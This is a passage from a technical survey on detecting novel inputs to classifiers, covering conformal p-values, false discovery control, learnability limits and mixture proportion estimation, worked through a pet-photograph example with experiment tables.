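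Including the accepted novel inputs, failures make up at most this fraction of the whole stream:

(1−π)·α + π·a_N

where a_N is the novel acceptance rate. With a weight of 0.02 and α = 5%, the pet classifier accepts A and C, which give wrong answers to 1.8% of known photographs. Adding B would raise this to 7.8%. At a 10% novel share, accepted failures make up 5.1% of the stream, already above 5%, and the formula gives a limit of 8.0%. At a 30% share they make up 11.8%, and the limit is 14.0%.

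An operator who does not know a_N has to assume it could be 1. The limit is useful only when few inputs are novel. For example, if novel inputs never exceed 1% of the stream, setting α to 4% keeps accepted failures below 5% of the stream, since 0.99 × 4% + 1% = 4.96%. This bound holds whatever the novel inputs look like.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) proposed a guarantee for e, the error rate among accepted known inputs. Their method searches for a threshold by repeated halving. At each step it computes an upper confidence limit for e from the number of held-out inputs accepted and the number of those misclassified. It divides the permitted chance of a false guarantee among the steps, so that the limit at the final threshold holds with, say, 95% probability. If 779 of 999 held-out pet photographs fall in A and C and the classifier gets 18 of them wrong, the observed error rate is 2.3% and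 the guaranteed limit is about 4.1%. Using 4.1% in the formula for the failure rate gives 8.7% at a 10% novel share and 19.6% at a 30% share. These two figures also depend on knowing that the rule accepts 35% of novel photographs.

### Flagging novel inputs in a batch

An operator who processes inputs in batches can ask how many of the flagged inputs are novel. Suppose 10 of 1,000 inputs are novel, and a threshold that rejects 5% of known inputs catches all 10. It also flags about 50 known inputs, so about 83% of its flags are false alarms. The expected fraction of false alarms among flagged inputs is called the false discovery rate.

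To control it, the operator first computes a conformal p-value for each input:

p = (1 + number of held-out scores at least as high as the input's) / (n+1)

A known input has a p-value of β or less with probability at most β. Rejecting when p ≤ α is the same rule as the conformal threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure replaces the fixed cut-off α by one that depends on the batch. For m inputs it works as follows:

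1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most αk/m.
3. Flag the k inputs with the smallest p-values.

For a batch of ten inputs with α = 10%, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on. If the four smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.012, 0.035 and 0.038 and the rest exceed 0.1, the procedure flags four inputs. The third p-value is above its limit of 0.03, but that input is still flagged because the fourth p-value is below its limit of 0.04.

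The standard proof for this procedure assumes independent p-values, but conformal p-values are dependent because they all use the same held-out scores. If those scores are high, every p-value in the batch goes up. Bates and colleagues proved that this dependence is harmless, since a larger p-value for one known input never makes large p-values for the others less probable. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) also uses this property to show that the procedure keeps its guarantee.

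Other ways of combining p-values are less robust. Fisher's combination test adds up the logarithms of the p-values to decide whether a batch contains any novel input. Bates and colleagues calculated that when the batch is three times as large as the calibration set, the test raises a false alarm 20.5% of the time instead of the intended 5%. For the worst tenth of calibration sets, the rate exceeds 70%. They derived a correction that brings the average rate back to 5%.

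### How the novel share enters the bound

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps the false discovery rate at or below (1−π)·α, where π is the share of novel inputs in the batch. With α = 10%, the limit is 9% if a tenth of the batch is novel and 5% if half is. The operator does not need to know π, because the limit never exceeds α.

*Adaptive novelty detection with false discovery rate guarantee* (Marandon, Lei and colleagues, 2022) also gives a lower bound on the false discovery rate. When α(n+1)/m is a whole number, the rate equals exactly (1−π)·α. With n = 999 held-out inputs, a batch of m = 100 and α = 10%, α(n+1)/m is 1, so a batch with 10 novel inputs has a false discovery rate of exactly 9%, however good or bad the score is. A useless score flags nothing in 90% of batches, and in the other 10%, nine tenths of what it flags is known on average, which gives 9% overall. A low false discovery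 rate therefore doesn't show that the system catches novel inputs.

In the pet classifier example, whether the procedure flags anything depends on the novel share. With a large calibration set and a weight of 0.2, photographs in groups A, B, C and D have p-values of about 1, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.02. In a batch of 1,000 with a 10% novel share, group D holds 18 known and 50 novel photographs. To be flagged at α = 20%, these 68 photographs would need a p-value of at most 20% × 68/1,000 = 0.0136. Theirs is about 0.02, so the procedure flags nothing. It starts to flag group D only when the novel share reaches 16.7%.

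When 10% of inputs are novel, answering group D costs 57.2 at the pet example's prices, and rejecting it costs 4.5. Limiting false alarms saves reviewers' time, but here it makes the operator answer photographs that should go to a person. The false discovery rate also counts every flagged known input as a false alarm, including the 40% of known photographs in D that the classifier would get wrong.

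Calibration also takes more data when a large batch contains few novel inputs. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n+1), so flagging a single input in a batch of 1,000 at α = 10% takes at least 9,999 held-out inputs. If the operator can count on at least 50 flags, about 200 are enough. When known inputs are plentiful, Marandon and colleagues recommend holding out as many of them as there are inputs in the batch.

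### Storey's correction

Because the true limit is (1−π)·α, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is stricter than it needs to be when many inputs are novel. Storey's correction estimates the share of known inputs from the batch and runs the procedure at a higher level. Novel inputs tend to have small p-values, so most p-values above some cut-off λ belong to known inputs. A fraction 1−λ of known inputs should lie there, which gives the estimate

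estimated known share = (1 + number of p-values above λ) / (m(1−λ))

The operator then uses α divided by this estimate in place of α.

In the pet example with a 30% novel share and α = 10%, group D holds 14 known and 150 novel photographs. Its p-value of 0.02 is above the limit of 10% × 164/1,000 = 0.0164, so the uncorrected procedure flags nothing. With λ = 1/3, only the 505 photographs in group A count toward the estimate of the known share, which is 0.76. The level rises to 13.2% and the limit to 0.0216, so the procedure flags group D. Of the 164 flagged photographs, 14 are known, so the actual fraction of false alarms is 8.5%.

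The estimate of 0.76 is above the true value of 0.70, partly because 15 novel photographs look like ordinary portraits and count as known. This makes the procedure somewhat stricter than necessary. A small λ makes the overestimate worse, while a λ close to 1 leaves few p-values to count, so the estimate varies more from batch to batch. Storey suggested 0.5 as a compromise, according to *DSDE* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The next section covers more general estimators of the share.

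Storey's correction can fail when p-values are dependent, but Bates and colleagues proved that it keeps the false discovery rate at or below α for conformal p-values. Marandon and colleagues extended the proof to scores that depend on the batch.

Geng and colleagues use the formula to estimate a different share, the fraction of classifiers for which a given image is known. They run the image through seven classifiers and compute a p-value from each. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, this cut the novel acceptance rate from 11.07% for the best single classifier to 3.31%. Because the fraction describes one image, it cannot be used as an estimate of 1−π.

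### Experiments with false discovery control

Bates and colleagues tested these procedures on seven public datasets, including credit card fraud and mammograms. Each test batch had up to 2,000 inputs, 10% of them novel. They scored inputs with an isolation forest, a novelty detector trained only on known inputs. The target false discovery rate was 20%, with Storey's correction. They repeated the experiment with many calibration sets to simulate different practitioners drawing their own. The adjusted p-values in the table use the bound that holds at every threshold at once with 90% confidence.

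| Dataset | Ordinary p-values: false discovery rate, 90th percentile | Ordinary: novel inputs caught | Adjusted p-values: false discovery rate, 90th percentile | Adjusted: novel inputs caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 22.8% | 98.1% | 19.8% | 98.0% |
| KDDCup99 (network intrusions) | 23.0% | 75.4% | 16.8% | 68.4% |
| Credit card | 22.8% | 67.9% | 20.2% | 61.1% |
| Digits | 26.6% | 41.7% | 17.3% | 9.6% |
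| Mammography | 28.6% | 17.6% | 17.0% | 5.9% |

The average false discovery rate with ordinary p-values was at most 20.2% on every dataset, but a tenth of the practitioners had rates noticeably above the target. The adjustment largely fixed this. It lost few detections where the score separated known and novel inputs well, but most of them where it did not. On ALOI, which has 1,508 novel inputs among more than 280,000 known ones, ordinary and adjusted p-values both met the target but detected almost no novel inputs.

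Marandon and colleagues tried to improve the score by using the unlabelled batch to learn it. Their method, AdaDetect, splits the known inputs into two parts and trains a classifier to distinguish the first part from a pool containing the second part and the batch. Novel inputs occur only in the pool, so they tend to get high scores. The training must not depend on the order of inputs within the pool, which keeps the second part exchangeable with the known inputs in the batch. AdaDetect then uses the second part to compute the p-values, and the false discovery bound holds even if the classifier is poor.

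The best score for this purpose is again the novelty ratio g, or any increasing function of it. They proved that a flexible classifier trained with the usual cross-entropy loss approximates such a function. Their experiments used 5,000 known inputs and batches of 1,000, again 10% novel, with a target of 10%. The table gives the average fraction of novel inputs caught.

| Dataset | Best detector trained on known inputs only | AdaDetect with a random forest | Best AdaDetect variant |
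|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 45% | 99% | 99% |
| KDDCup99 | 56% | 99% | 99% |
| Credit card | 39% | 85% | 85% |
| Mammography | 5% | 48% | 48% |
| Musk | 0% | 4% | 40% |
| MNIST (handwritten 4s known, 9s novel) | 3% | 3% | 93% |

No method's average false discovery rate exceeded 10%. The last column shows the best variant chosen in hindsight, so it overstates what an operator would get. The MNIST comparison is quite direct, though, because both results come from the same kind of image network. It caught 3% of the 9s when it learned only from 4s, and 93% when it also learned from the unlabelled batch.

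### Failures among accepted inputs

False discovery control limits mistakes among the flagged inputs, while the operator of a classifier usually cares more about the accepted ones. Conformal selection, a method by Jin and Candès, can reverse the roles. It treats "the classifier's answer is wrong" as the hypothesis to reject, and accepts an input only if there is enough evidence against it. In a simple form, the p-value of an input is

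p = (1 + number of held-out inputs that the classifier gets wrong and that score no higher) / (n+1)

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, applied to these p-values, accepts the inputs with the lowest scores and keeps the expected failure rate among them at or below a chosen level. Operators want this guarantee, but it requires the held-out inputs and their labels to be exchangeable with the stream. Novel inputs violate this requirement because the held-out set contains none.

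With a weight of 0.02 and a target of 5%, the procedure in effect estimates the pet classifier's failure rate as the fraction of held-out photographs that the classifier accepts but misclassifies. That fraction is 1.8% for groups A and C, so the estimate is 18 failures among 1,000 photographs.

| Novel share | Accepted photographs | Estimated failure rate | Actual failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
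| 0% | 780 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 10% | 737 | 2.4% | 6.9% |
| 30% | 651 | 2.8% | 18.1% |

The estimate barely changes as the share grows, so the procedure accepts A and C in all three cases. Adding group B would raise the estimate above 5%.

### Why reweighting does not repair the guarantee

When inputs in use are distributed differently from the held-out ones, a common remedy is to weight each held-out input by the ratio of its probability in use to its probability in the held-out set. For a mixture, this weight is (1−π) + π·g(x). When 10% of inputs are novel, the weights of pet groups A, B, C and D are 0.91, 0.98, 1.28 and 3.4. The weighted held-out set has the same make-up as the stream, so it gives the correct acceptance rate, 73.7% of photographs, for a system that accepts A and C.

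But the predicted failure rate is still 2.4%. Reweighting assumes that an input with a given appearance has the same chance of a wrong answer in use as in the held-out set. In group C, the classifier is wrong on 5% of known photographs, but it is wrong on all the novel ones, so a third of the accepted photographs in C are failures at a 10% share. An operator who knew both π and g could correct for this by replacing r(x) with

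((1−π)·r(x) + π·g(x)) / ((1−π) + π·g(x))

With this correction, the estimate for the pet classifier matches the true value, 6.9%. But the correction relies on the estimates of π and g, so the guarantee would no longer hold without assumptions.

Weighting cannot correct the estimate where known inputs have zero density. Suppose a fifth of the novel photographs are X-rays, which no known photograph resembles, and they happen to get low scores. If 10% of inputs are novel, the system accepts 20 X-rays per 1,000 inputs. The novelty ratio is infinite for these X-rays, and the held-out set has no similar example to weight, so the estimate misses all 20 failures. The problem is milder where known inputs are rare but present. If 30% of inputs are novel, the 2% of held-out photographs in group D would have to represent 16.4% of the stream, and the estimate would depend heavily on a few photographs.

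### Novel inputs in the calibration set

An operator who collects held-out inputs by recording the stream may include novel ones by mistake. For this case, *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) proposes approximately cleaning the calibration set before computing p-values.

Novel inputs in the held-out data can make the threshold too high or too low, depending on how they score. Suppose 30 of the 999 held-out inputs are novel and all of them score above the threshold. Only 19 of the 49 scores above the 950th then come from known inputs, so the system rejects about 2% of known inputs instead of 5%. The bound still holds, but the threshold is too high and the system accepts more novel inputs. If the 30 novel inputs all score low, the system rejects slightly more than 5% of known inputs.

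### What known inputs alone cannot provide

Conformal calibration sets a threshold for a given score, and a better score would make that threshold more useful. A 2024 theorem by Franc and colleagues limits how far an operator can improve the score using only known inputs. They call the problem learnable if some method, given enough known inputs, comes as close as desired to the lowest SCOD objective and to the required known acceptance rate, with any desired probability. The same sample size must suffice for all distributions of known and novel inputs and for every novel share. They proved that no such method exists when there are at least two different rejection rules to choose from.

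The difficulty is that the known inputs are the same whatever the novel inputs are like. Suppose the pet classifier must accept at least 80% of known photographs, and the operator gives equal weight to the error rate on accepted known photographs and the novel acceptance rate. The novel photographs might all fall in group B, or they might all fall in group C.

- If they all fall in B, accepting A, C and D meets the 80% requirement and lets in no novel photographs. The objective is 0.016.
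- If they all fall in C, accepting A and half of B does the same, with an objective of 0.028.

A method that uses only known photographs gets the same data in both worlds, so it must use the same rule in both. Groups A and D hold only 72% of known photographs, so the rule has to accept some of B or C. At best it accepts 28.6% of each, so in at least one world it accepts 28.6% or more of the novel photographs. Its objective there is at least 0.158, which is 0.13 above the optimum. Collecting more known photographs would not reduce this gap.

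The formal proof instead starts from Fang and colleagues' 2022 result that novelty detection with fixed costs is not learnable from known inputs alone. Franc and colleagues showed that every SCOD problem has the same best rule as some fixed-cost problem, because both rules put a threshold on r(x) plus a weight times g(x). A rule that is nearly optimal for the SCOD problem is also nearly optimal for its fixed-cost counterpart, so a method that could learn the SCOD rule from known inputs alone would solve a problem that Fang and colleagues had proved unsolvable.

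The theorem does not conflict with the conformal bound, because the bound concerns only known inputs. The theorem also does not rule out methods that assume something about novel inputs, for example that they are rare among clear portraits of common breeds. Such a method can do well if its assumption is right, but the assumption cannot be confirmed from known inputs.

Another option is Franc and colleagues' method, POSCOD, which learns the novelty ratio from known inputs and an unlabelled sample of the deployment mixture. They tested it with ImageNet as the known data and a sample in which half the images were novel, and scored it on the averaged SCOD objective described earlier, where lower is better.

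| Source of the novelty score | SSB-Hard | Textures |
|---|---|---|
| Best listed combination with an existing novelty score | 16.99 | 6.95 |
| Learned from the unlabelled mixture | 6.37 | 4.38 |
| Learned from novel images identified as such | 6.10 | 4.48 |

The unlabelled mixture was almost as useful as a clean sample of novel images. The method assumes that the novel distribution is not itself a mixture containing some of the known distribution. Otherwise, part of the novel distribution would be indistinguishable from a larger share of known inputs.

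POSCOD sets its threshold on the same known inputs that it uses for training, so the conformal guarantee does not apply to it as published. Scores are often lower on training inputs than on new ones, so the system may reject more known inputs than intended. The operator can restore the bound on rejected known inputs by setting the threshold on a separate set of known inputs held back from training. The rule still benefits from the information about g in the mixture.

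## Estimating the share of novel inputs from unlabelled data

POSCOD learns the novelty ratio from an unlabelled sample of the deployment mixture. The same sample contains information about the novel share π. Estimating π from such a sample and known inputs is called mixture proportion estimation.

An operator can estimate the novel share from a shortage of familiar inputs, without deciding whether any particular input is novel. Group A, the clear portraits of common breeds, contains 70% of known photographs. Suppose the operator records a large batch in deployment and finds only 50.5% of it in group A. If more than 50.5/70 = 72.1% of the batch were known, known photographs in group A would alone make up more than 50.5% of it. So at least 27.9% of the batch is novel. The true share in this example is 30%.

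For any region of inputs, let k be the fraction of known inputs that fall in it, n the fraction of novel inputs and u the fraction of the deployment stream. Then

u = (1−π)·k + π·n

Since n cannot be negative, π is at least 1 − u/k. Putting the first formula into this bound gives

1 − u/k = π·(1 − n/k)

so the bound falls short of π to the extent that novel inputs also land in the region. The table gives the bounds for a true share of 30% and the three kinds of novelty used earlier.

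| Region | Known inputs in it | Bound, original mix | Bound, far novelty | Bound, near novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 27.9% | 30.0% | 12.9% |
| A and B | 90% | 23.3% | 28.3% | 6.7% |
| A, B and C | 98% | 14.7% | 26.9% | 2.4% |

Group A gives the highest bound in every column because it has the lowest novelty ratio g. With far novelty the bound is exact, since no furniture looks like a clear portrait of a pet. With near novelty, 40% of the foxes and wolves fall in group A and offset most of the drop in the number of pets there.

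### What can be identified

If the operator could try every possible region with unlimited data, the highest bound would be π·(1 − g_min), where g_min is the smallest novelty ratio in any region. This bound equals π only if g_min is zero.

Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, stated the condition exactly. They call the novel distribution P_N proper with respect to the known distribution P_K if there is no decomposition

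P_N = (1−γ)·Q + γ·P_K

in which Q is a probability distribution and γ is above 0 and at most 1. Later papers call this condition irreducibility, and POSCOD relies on it too. Blanchard and colleagues proved that when the stream differs from the known inputs, exactly one share goes with a proper novel distribution, and it is the smallest share that can explain the stream. If the real novel distribution is not proper, the real share is larger, and the estimate is still a valid lower bound.

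The near novelty in the pet example does not meet the condition. Its photographs fall 40, 30, 20 and 10% in groups A, B, C and D, and 57.1% of them could be distributed exactly like the known photographs. A stream with 30% of these photographs has the same share in each group as a stream with 12.9% of novel photographs that fall 0, 43.3, 36.0 and 20.7% in the four groups, so no amount of unlabelled data is enough to distinguish the two streams.

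Irreducibility requires only that g come arbitrarily close to zero, so it can hold even when novel inputs occur everywhere. *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013) gives the example of two bell curves with different centres, where the known curve is at least as wide as the novel one. Far out on one side, novel inputs become vanishingly rare compared with known ones. If the novel curve instead has the same centre as the known one and is twice as wide, g is never below 0.5, and the estimate cannot exceed half the true share.

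Blanchard and colleagues proved that, even when the condition holds, no upper confidence bound on π works for all distributions, except for trivial bounds and cases such as a finite set of possible inputs. For example, every input in a stream could be novel, with the novel inputs distributed like known ones except that they never fall in a tiny region holding perhaps one known input in a million. This novel distribution is proper, so the correct share is 100%, but samples of ordinary size would show no difference between novel and known inputs. For the same reason, no estimator's error shrinks at a guaranteed rate for every distribution.

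An operator therefore needs outside information to get more than a lower bound. If the operator of the pet classifier knew that g was 0.571 in group A, they could divide 12.9% by 1 − 0.571 to recover the true 30%. If they knew only that g_min was at most 0.6, the share could be anything from 12.9% to 32.1%.

Some researchers have tried to relax the condition. In *Towards Mixture Proportion Estimation without Irreducibility*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2020) replace the original problem with a slightly altered one that satisfies it, and prove that this causes less bias than the violated condition would. In *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility*, Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues (2023) give a more general condition under which π is identifiable, and a resampling step that adapts existing estimators to it. Both groups report smaller errors than with earlier methods. But neither method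 can distinguish two streams with identical make-up, so the operator has to decide whether the new assumptions are more plausible than irreducibility.

### Subtracting the known inputs

Testing candidate shares by subtraction gives the same bound. If the share were 25%, known photographs in group A would make up 0.75 × 70% = 52.5% of the stream, but group A holds only 50.5% of it. Group A would then have to contain −8% of the novel photographs, so the share must be higher. The smallest share that avoids a negative number is 27.9%.

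Real photographs do not come in four groups, and hardly any two are identical, so an operator cannot subtract counts in this way. Ramaswamy, Scott and Tewari (2016), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation via Kernel Embedding of Distributions*, get around this with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. They represent each sample by its average similarity to every possible input. Their algorithm works with λ = 1/π:

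1. For a candidate λ, compute λ times the stream's representation plus (1−λ) times that of the known inputs. If λ is right, the result represents the novel inputs.
2. Find the weighted average of the recorded inputs that comes closest to this result, using weights that are not negative and sum to one. The remaining distance d(λ) shows how far the candidate is from any real distribution.
3. Search for the point where d(λ) starts to rise steeply. The distance stays near zero while λ is too small or exactly right, and grows once the subtraction produces negative amounts.

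The search starts with λ between 1 and 10 and halves this range until it is narrower than 0.04. At each step it estimates the slope of d at the midpoint and compares it with a threshold. Ramaswamy and colleagues give two versions of the method. KM1 sets the threshold from the sample size, and KM2 takes 80% of the slope at λ = 1 plus 20% of the slope that d approaches for very large λ.

Since λ is 1/π, the upper limit of 10 on λ means that the algorithm as published cannot return a novel share below 10%. An operator who expects a share of 1% would need to raise the limit above 100. The guarantee for one version of the estimator also requires a sample size that grows with λ², so the required sample is 900 times as large at a 1% share as at a 30% share.

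On six standard datasets, with 400 to 3,200 inputs in total, KM1 and KM2 did about as well as or better than three rival methods, except on the mushroom dataset. *An Unbiased Risk Estimator for Learning with Augmented Classes* (2019) later used the same approach to train classifiers that encounter new classes once in use.

Papers on mixture proportion estimation often report the known share instead of the novel one. Ramaswamy and colleagues call the known share κ*, so an estimate of 0.9 means that 10% of inputs are novel.

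### Finding the best region with a classifier

To find the region where g is lowest, the operator can train a classifier to distinguish known inputs from the unlabelled stream, as in AdaDetect. A good classifier ranks inputs by g even if the operator does not know π. It gives each input a single score, and familiar inputs cluster at one end of the scale.

*A Flexible Procedure for Mixture Proportion Estimation in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Lin, 2018) applies multiple-testing methods to these numbers. Storey's correction, described earlier, also follows this logic, using the inputs with large p-values as the region.

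Best-bin estimation, by Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*, chooses the region from the data:

1. Train a classifier on part of the known inputs and part of the stream, with a higher output for inputs that look known.
2. Compute its outputs for known inputs and stream inputs held out of training.
3. For each cut-off c, find the fraction k(c) of known inputs and the fraction u(c) of stream inputs with outputs of at least c.
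4. Choose the cut-off with the smallest value of u(c)/k(c) plus a margin for sampling error.
5. Estimate the known share as u(c)/k(c) at that cut-off, and the novel share as one minus this.

With n_u stream inputs and n_k known inputs held out, the margin is

(1/k(c)) · (√(ln(4/δ)/(2n_u)) + √(ln(4/δ)/(2n_k)))

multiplied by a constant slightly above 1. The number δ is the permitted chance that the margin is too small. Without a margin, the method would tend to pick a tiny bin whose ratio happened to be low.

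Suppose the operator of the pet classifier holds out 1,000 photographs of each kind, sets δ to 0.1 and leaves out the extra constant. If 30% of inputs are novel, the ratio plus the margin is about 0.844 for group A, 0.862 for A and B, and 0.941 for A, B and C. The method chooses A and estimates the novel share at 27.9%, apart from sampling error.

The estimate converges to the true share if some cut-off gives a bin that contains a fixed fraction of the known inputs and no novel ones. Garg and colleagues call this the pure positive bin property. Otherwise the method overestimates the known share by π·n/k for the bin it uses, which is the same shortfall in the novel share as before. A purer bin reduces this bias, and a larger one reduces the sampling error.

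A flexible neural network can memorize its training data and learn to confidently classify known inputs from the stream as if they were novel. The bin then degrades during training, which spoils the estimate. To prevent this, Garg and colleagues alternate between estimating and training in a procedure called TEDⁿ. After 100 rounds of ordinary training, each new round starts with a best-bin estimate of the known share. The procedure removes that fraction of the stream from the training data, choosing the inputs that look most like known ones. It then trains the network to separate known inputs from the rest.

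They tested the estimators on mixtures in which half the unlabelled inputs were novel. The table gives the average absolute error in percentage points. The Elkan and Noto column is for an older method that is exact only if known and novel inputs never look alike.

| Known against novel | TEDⁿ | Best-bin estimation | Elkan and Noto | KM2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, five classes against the other five | 2.6 | 9.1 | 19.2 | 16.8 |
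| CIFAR-10, dogs and cats | 7.8 | 17.6 | 22.6 | 33.1 |
| Handwritten digits, 0–4 and 5–9 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 8.0 | 2.9 |
| Handwritten digits, 1 and 7 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Film reviews, by sentiment | 0.8 | 1.1 | 12.0 | – |

The errors are largest for dogs and cats, the pair most like the near novelty in the pet example. They also depend on the network. When Garg and colleagues replaced the image network in the first row with a simpler one, the error of TEDⁿ rose to 22.5 points, compared with 17.7 for best-bin estimation without the alternating training. The columns for best-bin estimation and for Elkan and Noto use the best stopping point for training, which the researchers found with true labels. An operator would not have those labels, so these columns somewhat understate the errors to expect in practice.

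TEDⁿ is still a standard point of comparison. *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) uses it as a baseline on 20 tabular tasks. The larger tasks have about 200 labelled known inputs and a stream of 400 known and 400 novel inputs, so the novel share is again about half.

*Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence* (2026) replaces irreducibility with the assumption that two parts of an input are statistically independent within a class. If colour and background were independent among novel pet photographs, an operator could subtract different amounts of the known distribution from the stream and look for the amount that leaves them independent. The proportion is then a root of a quadratic equation. However, the operator would have no labelled novel photographs to check the assumption against.

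### Estimating without a clean sample

Operators of anomaly detectors often have a single unlabelled dataset and no separate sample of known inputs. They call the share of anomalies in the dataset the contamination factor, and commonly set the threshold so that this share of scores lies above it.

*Estimating the Contamination Factor's Distribution in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2022) proposes γGMM, which estimates the share of anomalies in unlabelled data, called the contamination factor. The method runs several unsupervised detectors, represents each input by its scores from them, and derives a probability distribution for the contamination factor. Using the mean of this distribution to set the threshold made detection more accurate in the experiments. An operator can also see from the distribution how uncertain the share is, which a single estimate would not show.

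Unsupervised detectors rely on rules of thumb, such as that anomalies lie far from normal inputs. For the pet classifier, when 30% of photographs are novel, a method that counted group D as the anomalies would estimate the share at 16.4% in the original mix, 28.4% with far novelty and 4.4% with near novelty. It would also estimate 2% on a stream without novel photographs, because some known photographs are strange. Mixture proportion estimation would avoid this last error because it uses a sample of known photographs to estimate how many strange ones to expect. An operator of a classifier usually has such a sample and should use it.

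### Sampling error when few inputs are novel

In the pet example, the sampling error in the estimate from group A is almost the same whatever the share. With 1,000 known photographs and 1,000 from the stream, the standard error is 2.7 percentage points at a 30% share and 2.9 at a 1% share. At a 30% share the estimate averages 27.9%, so it is informative despite the error. At a 1% share it averages 0.9%, and the standard error is about three times as large.

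A larger region is less sensitive to sampling error but misses more of the novel inputs. The table lists the choices for a 1% share of novel inputs and the original mix.

| Region | Estimate with unlimited data | Standard error, 1,000 of each | 10,000 of each | 100,000 of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.93% | 2.9 points | 0.92 points | 0.29 points |
| A and B | 0.78% | 1.5 points | 0.48 points | 0.15 points |
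| A, B and C | 0.49% | 0.67 points | 0.21 points | 0.07 points |

With 10,000 photographs of each kind, the estimate from A, B and C is more than two standard errors above zero, while the estimate from A alone is only one standard error above. Using A, B and C, the operator could therefore be fairly sure that some photographs are novel but would underestimate their share by half. Best-bin estimation makes the same trade-off between bias and sampling error. With 1,000 photographs of each kind and the same δ as before, it switches from group A to the region A, B and C when the share falls from 30% to 1%.

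Blanchard and colleagues turn the region bound into a confidence bound that holds for all distributions. They add a margin to u, subtract one from k, and take the highest resulting bound over all the candidate regions. For the three regions above, Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple margin, since it limits how far an observed fraction is likely to be from the true one. If 30% of the stream is novel, 1,000 photographs of each kind typically let the operator state with 90% confidence that at least 15% is novel. If only 1% is novel, the bound stays at zero until the operator has about 200,000 of each. Margins designed for fractions close to 0 or 1 would require fewer photographs.

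The experiments provide little evidence about this range. In the main tests of open-set label shift described below, between 22% and 64% of inputs were novel. An error of two or three percentage points is small at those shares, but it would make a 1% share undetectable.

### Drift that looks like novelty

All these estimators assume that the known inputs in the stream are distributed like the known sample. Suppose no novel photographs arrive, but a change of season brings fewer clear portraits, and group A falls from 70% of known photographs to 60%. The estimator treats the drop in group A as the effect of novel inputs and returns a novel share of 1 − 60/70 = 14.3% instead of zero. More data would reduce the variance of the estimate but would not correct this error.

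If the lost portraits move mostly to group B, so that the groups hold 60, 28, 9 and 3% of the stream, the group shares are the same as in a stream where 14.3% of photographs are novel and 76% of these fall in group B. An operator could immediately tell the two cases apart by looking at the photographs, but not from the unlabelled counts.

Drift toward inputs that are easier to classify has the same effect. If group A grows to 80% and the other groups shrink in proportion, group B falls from 20% to 13.3%, and the estimate from B is 33.3%. Any change in the distribution of known inputs reduces the share of some region, and the estimator uses the region whose share has fallen by the largest proportion. Blanchard and colleagues point out that testing for π = 0 is the same as testing whether the known sample and the stream come from one distribution. A positive result shows that they differ, but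 it is evidence of novelty only if the known inputs are assumed to be stable.

Drift also adds to the estimate when some inputs really are novel. At a true share of 10%, the estimate is 9.3% with the original mix and 22.1% when group A's share falls from 70% to 60%.

### Estimating the known classes at the same time

Sometimes only the frequencies of the known classes change, while each class looks the same as before. This is called label shift, and a clinic sees it when one disease spreads and another recedes. Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022) study the case where a novel class also appears in *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift*.

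Suppose the pet classifier's known sample is half dogs and half cats, and 80% of each are clear portraits that resemble nothing else. The stream is 70% dogs and 30% cats, with no novel photographs. Clear cat portraits are 40% of the known sample but 24% of the stream, so the simple estimator gives a novel share of 1 − 24/40 = 40%. Estimating each class separately avoids this error. Clear dog portraits make up 56% of the stream and 80% of dogs, so dogs are 56/80 = 70% of the stream. Cats are 24/80 = 30%, so the estimated novel share is zero.

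This works if each known class has some inputs that occur in no other class, known or novel. Garg and colleagues call this condition strong positivity and prove that it is enough to identify all the proportions. The proportions can also be identified if the known and novel inputs never overlap and the known classes are distinct enough to be told apart by their proportions. They also show that under a weaker condition, which every solvable problem must meet, two different answers can fit the same data.

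Estimating each class's share separately can make the estimated novel share much too low when there are many classes. Each estimate tends to be slightly too high, because other inputs fall in the class's region, and the novel share is what remains after subtracting all the estimates. Suppose the stream is 56% dogs, 24% cats and 20% novel photographs, and the classifier puts 5% of dogs among the clear cats and 5% of cats among the clear dogs. The separate estimates are 57.5% for dogs and 27.5% for cats, which leaves 15% for the novel share. With 100 classes, an excess of 0.3 percentage points in each would lower the estimated novel share by 30 points.

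The PULSE method of Garg and colleagues uses the separate estimates only for the relative proportions of the known classes:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled known inputs.
2. Estimate each known class's share of the stream with a version of best-bin estimation, using the classifier's outputs.
3. Rescale these estimates so that they sum to one.
4. Resample the known inputs to match the rescaled proportions.
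5. Compare the resampled known inputs with the stream and estimate a single novel share, alternating between estimation and training as TEDⁿ does.

In the example, rescaling gives 67.6% dogs and 32.4% cats among known inputs, close to the true 70% and 30%. The two clear regions together then contain 85% of known photographs and 68% of the stream, so the estimated share of novel inputs is 1 − 68/85 = 20%. Confusing a dog with a cat no longer affects the estimate, because both are known.

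The next table compares PULSE with separate estimates for each class and with a discriminator. The discriminator is a classifier that distinguishes the known sample from the stream, and it assumes no shift among the known classes. The figures are average absolute errors in the novel share, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Discriminator that ignores the shift | Separate estimate for each class | PULSE |
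|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 33.1 | 3.6 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.6 | 29.8 | 7.8 |
| Newsgroups-20 (online discussions) | 17.6 | 37.3 | 6.1 |
| DermNet (skin diseases) | 8.3 | 31.3 | 4.3 |
| BreakHis (tumour cells) | 9.1 | 5.9 | 5.4 |

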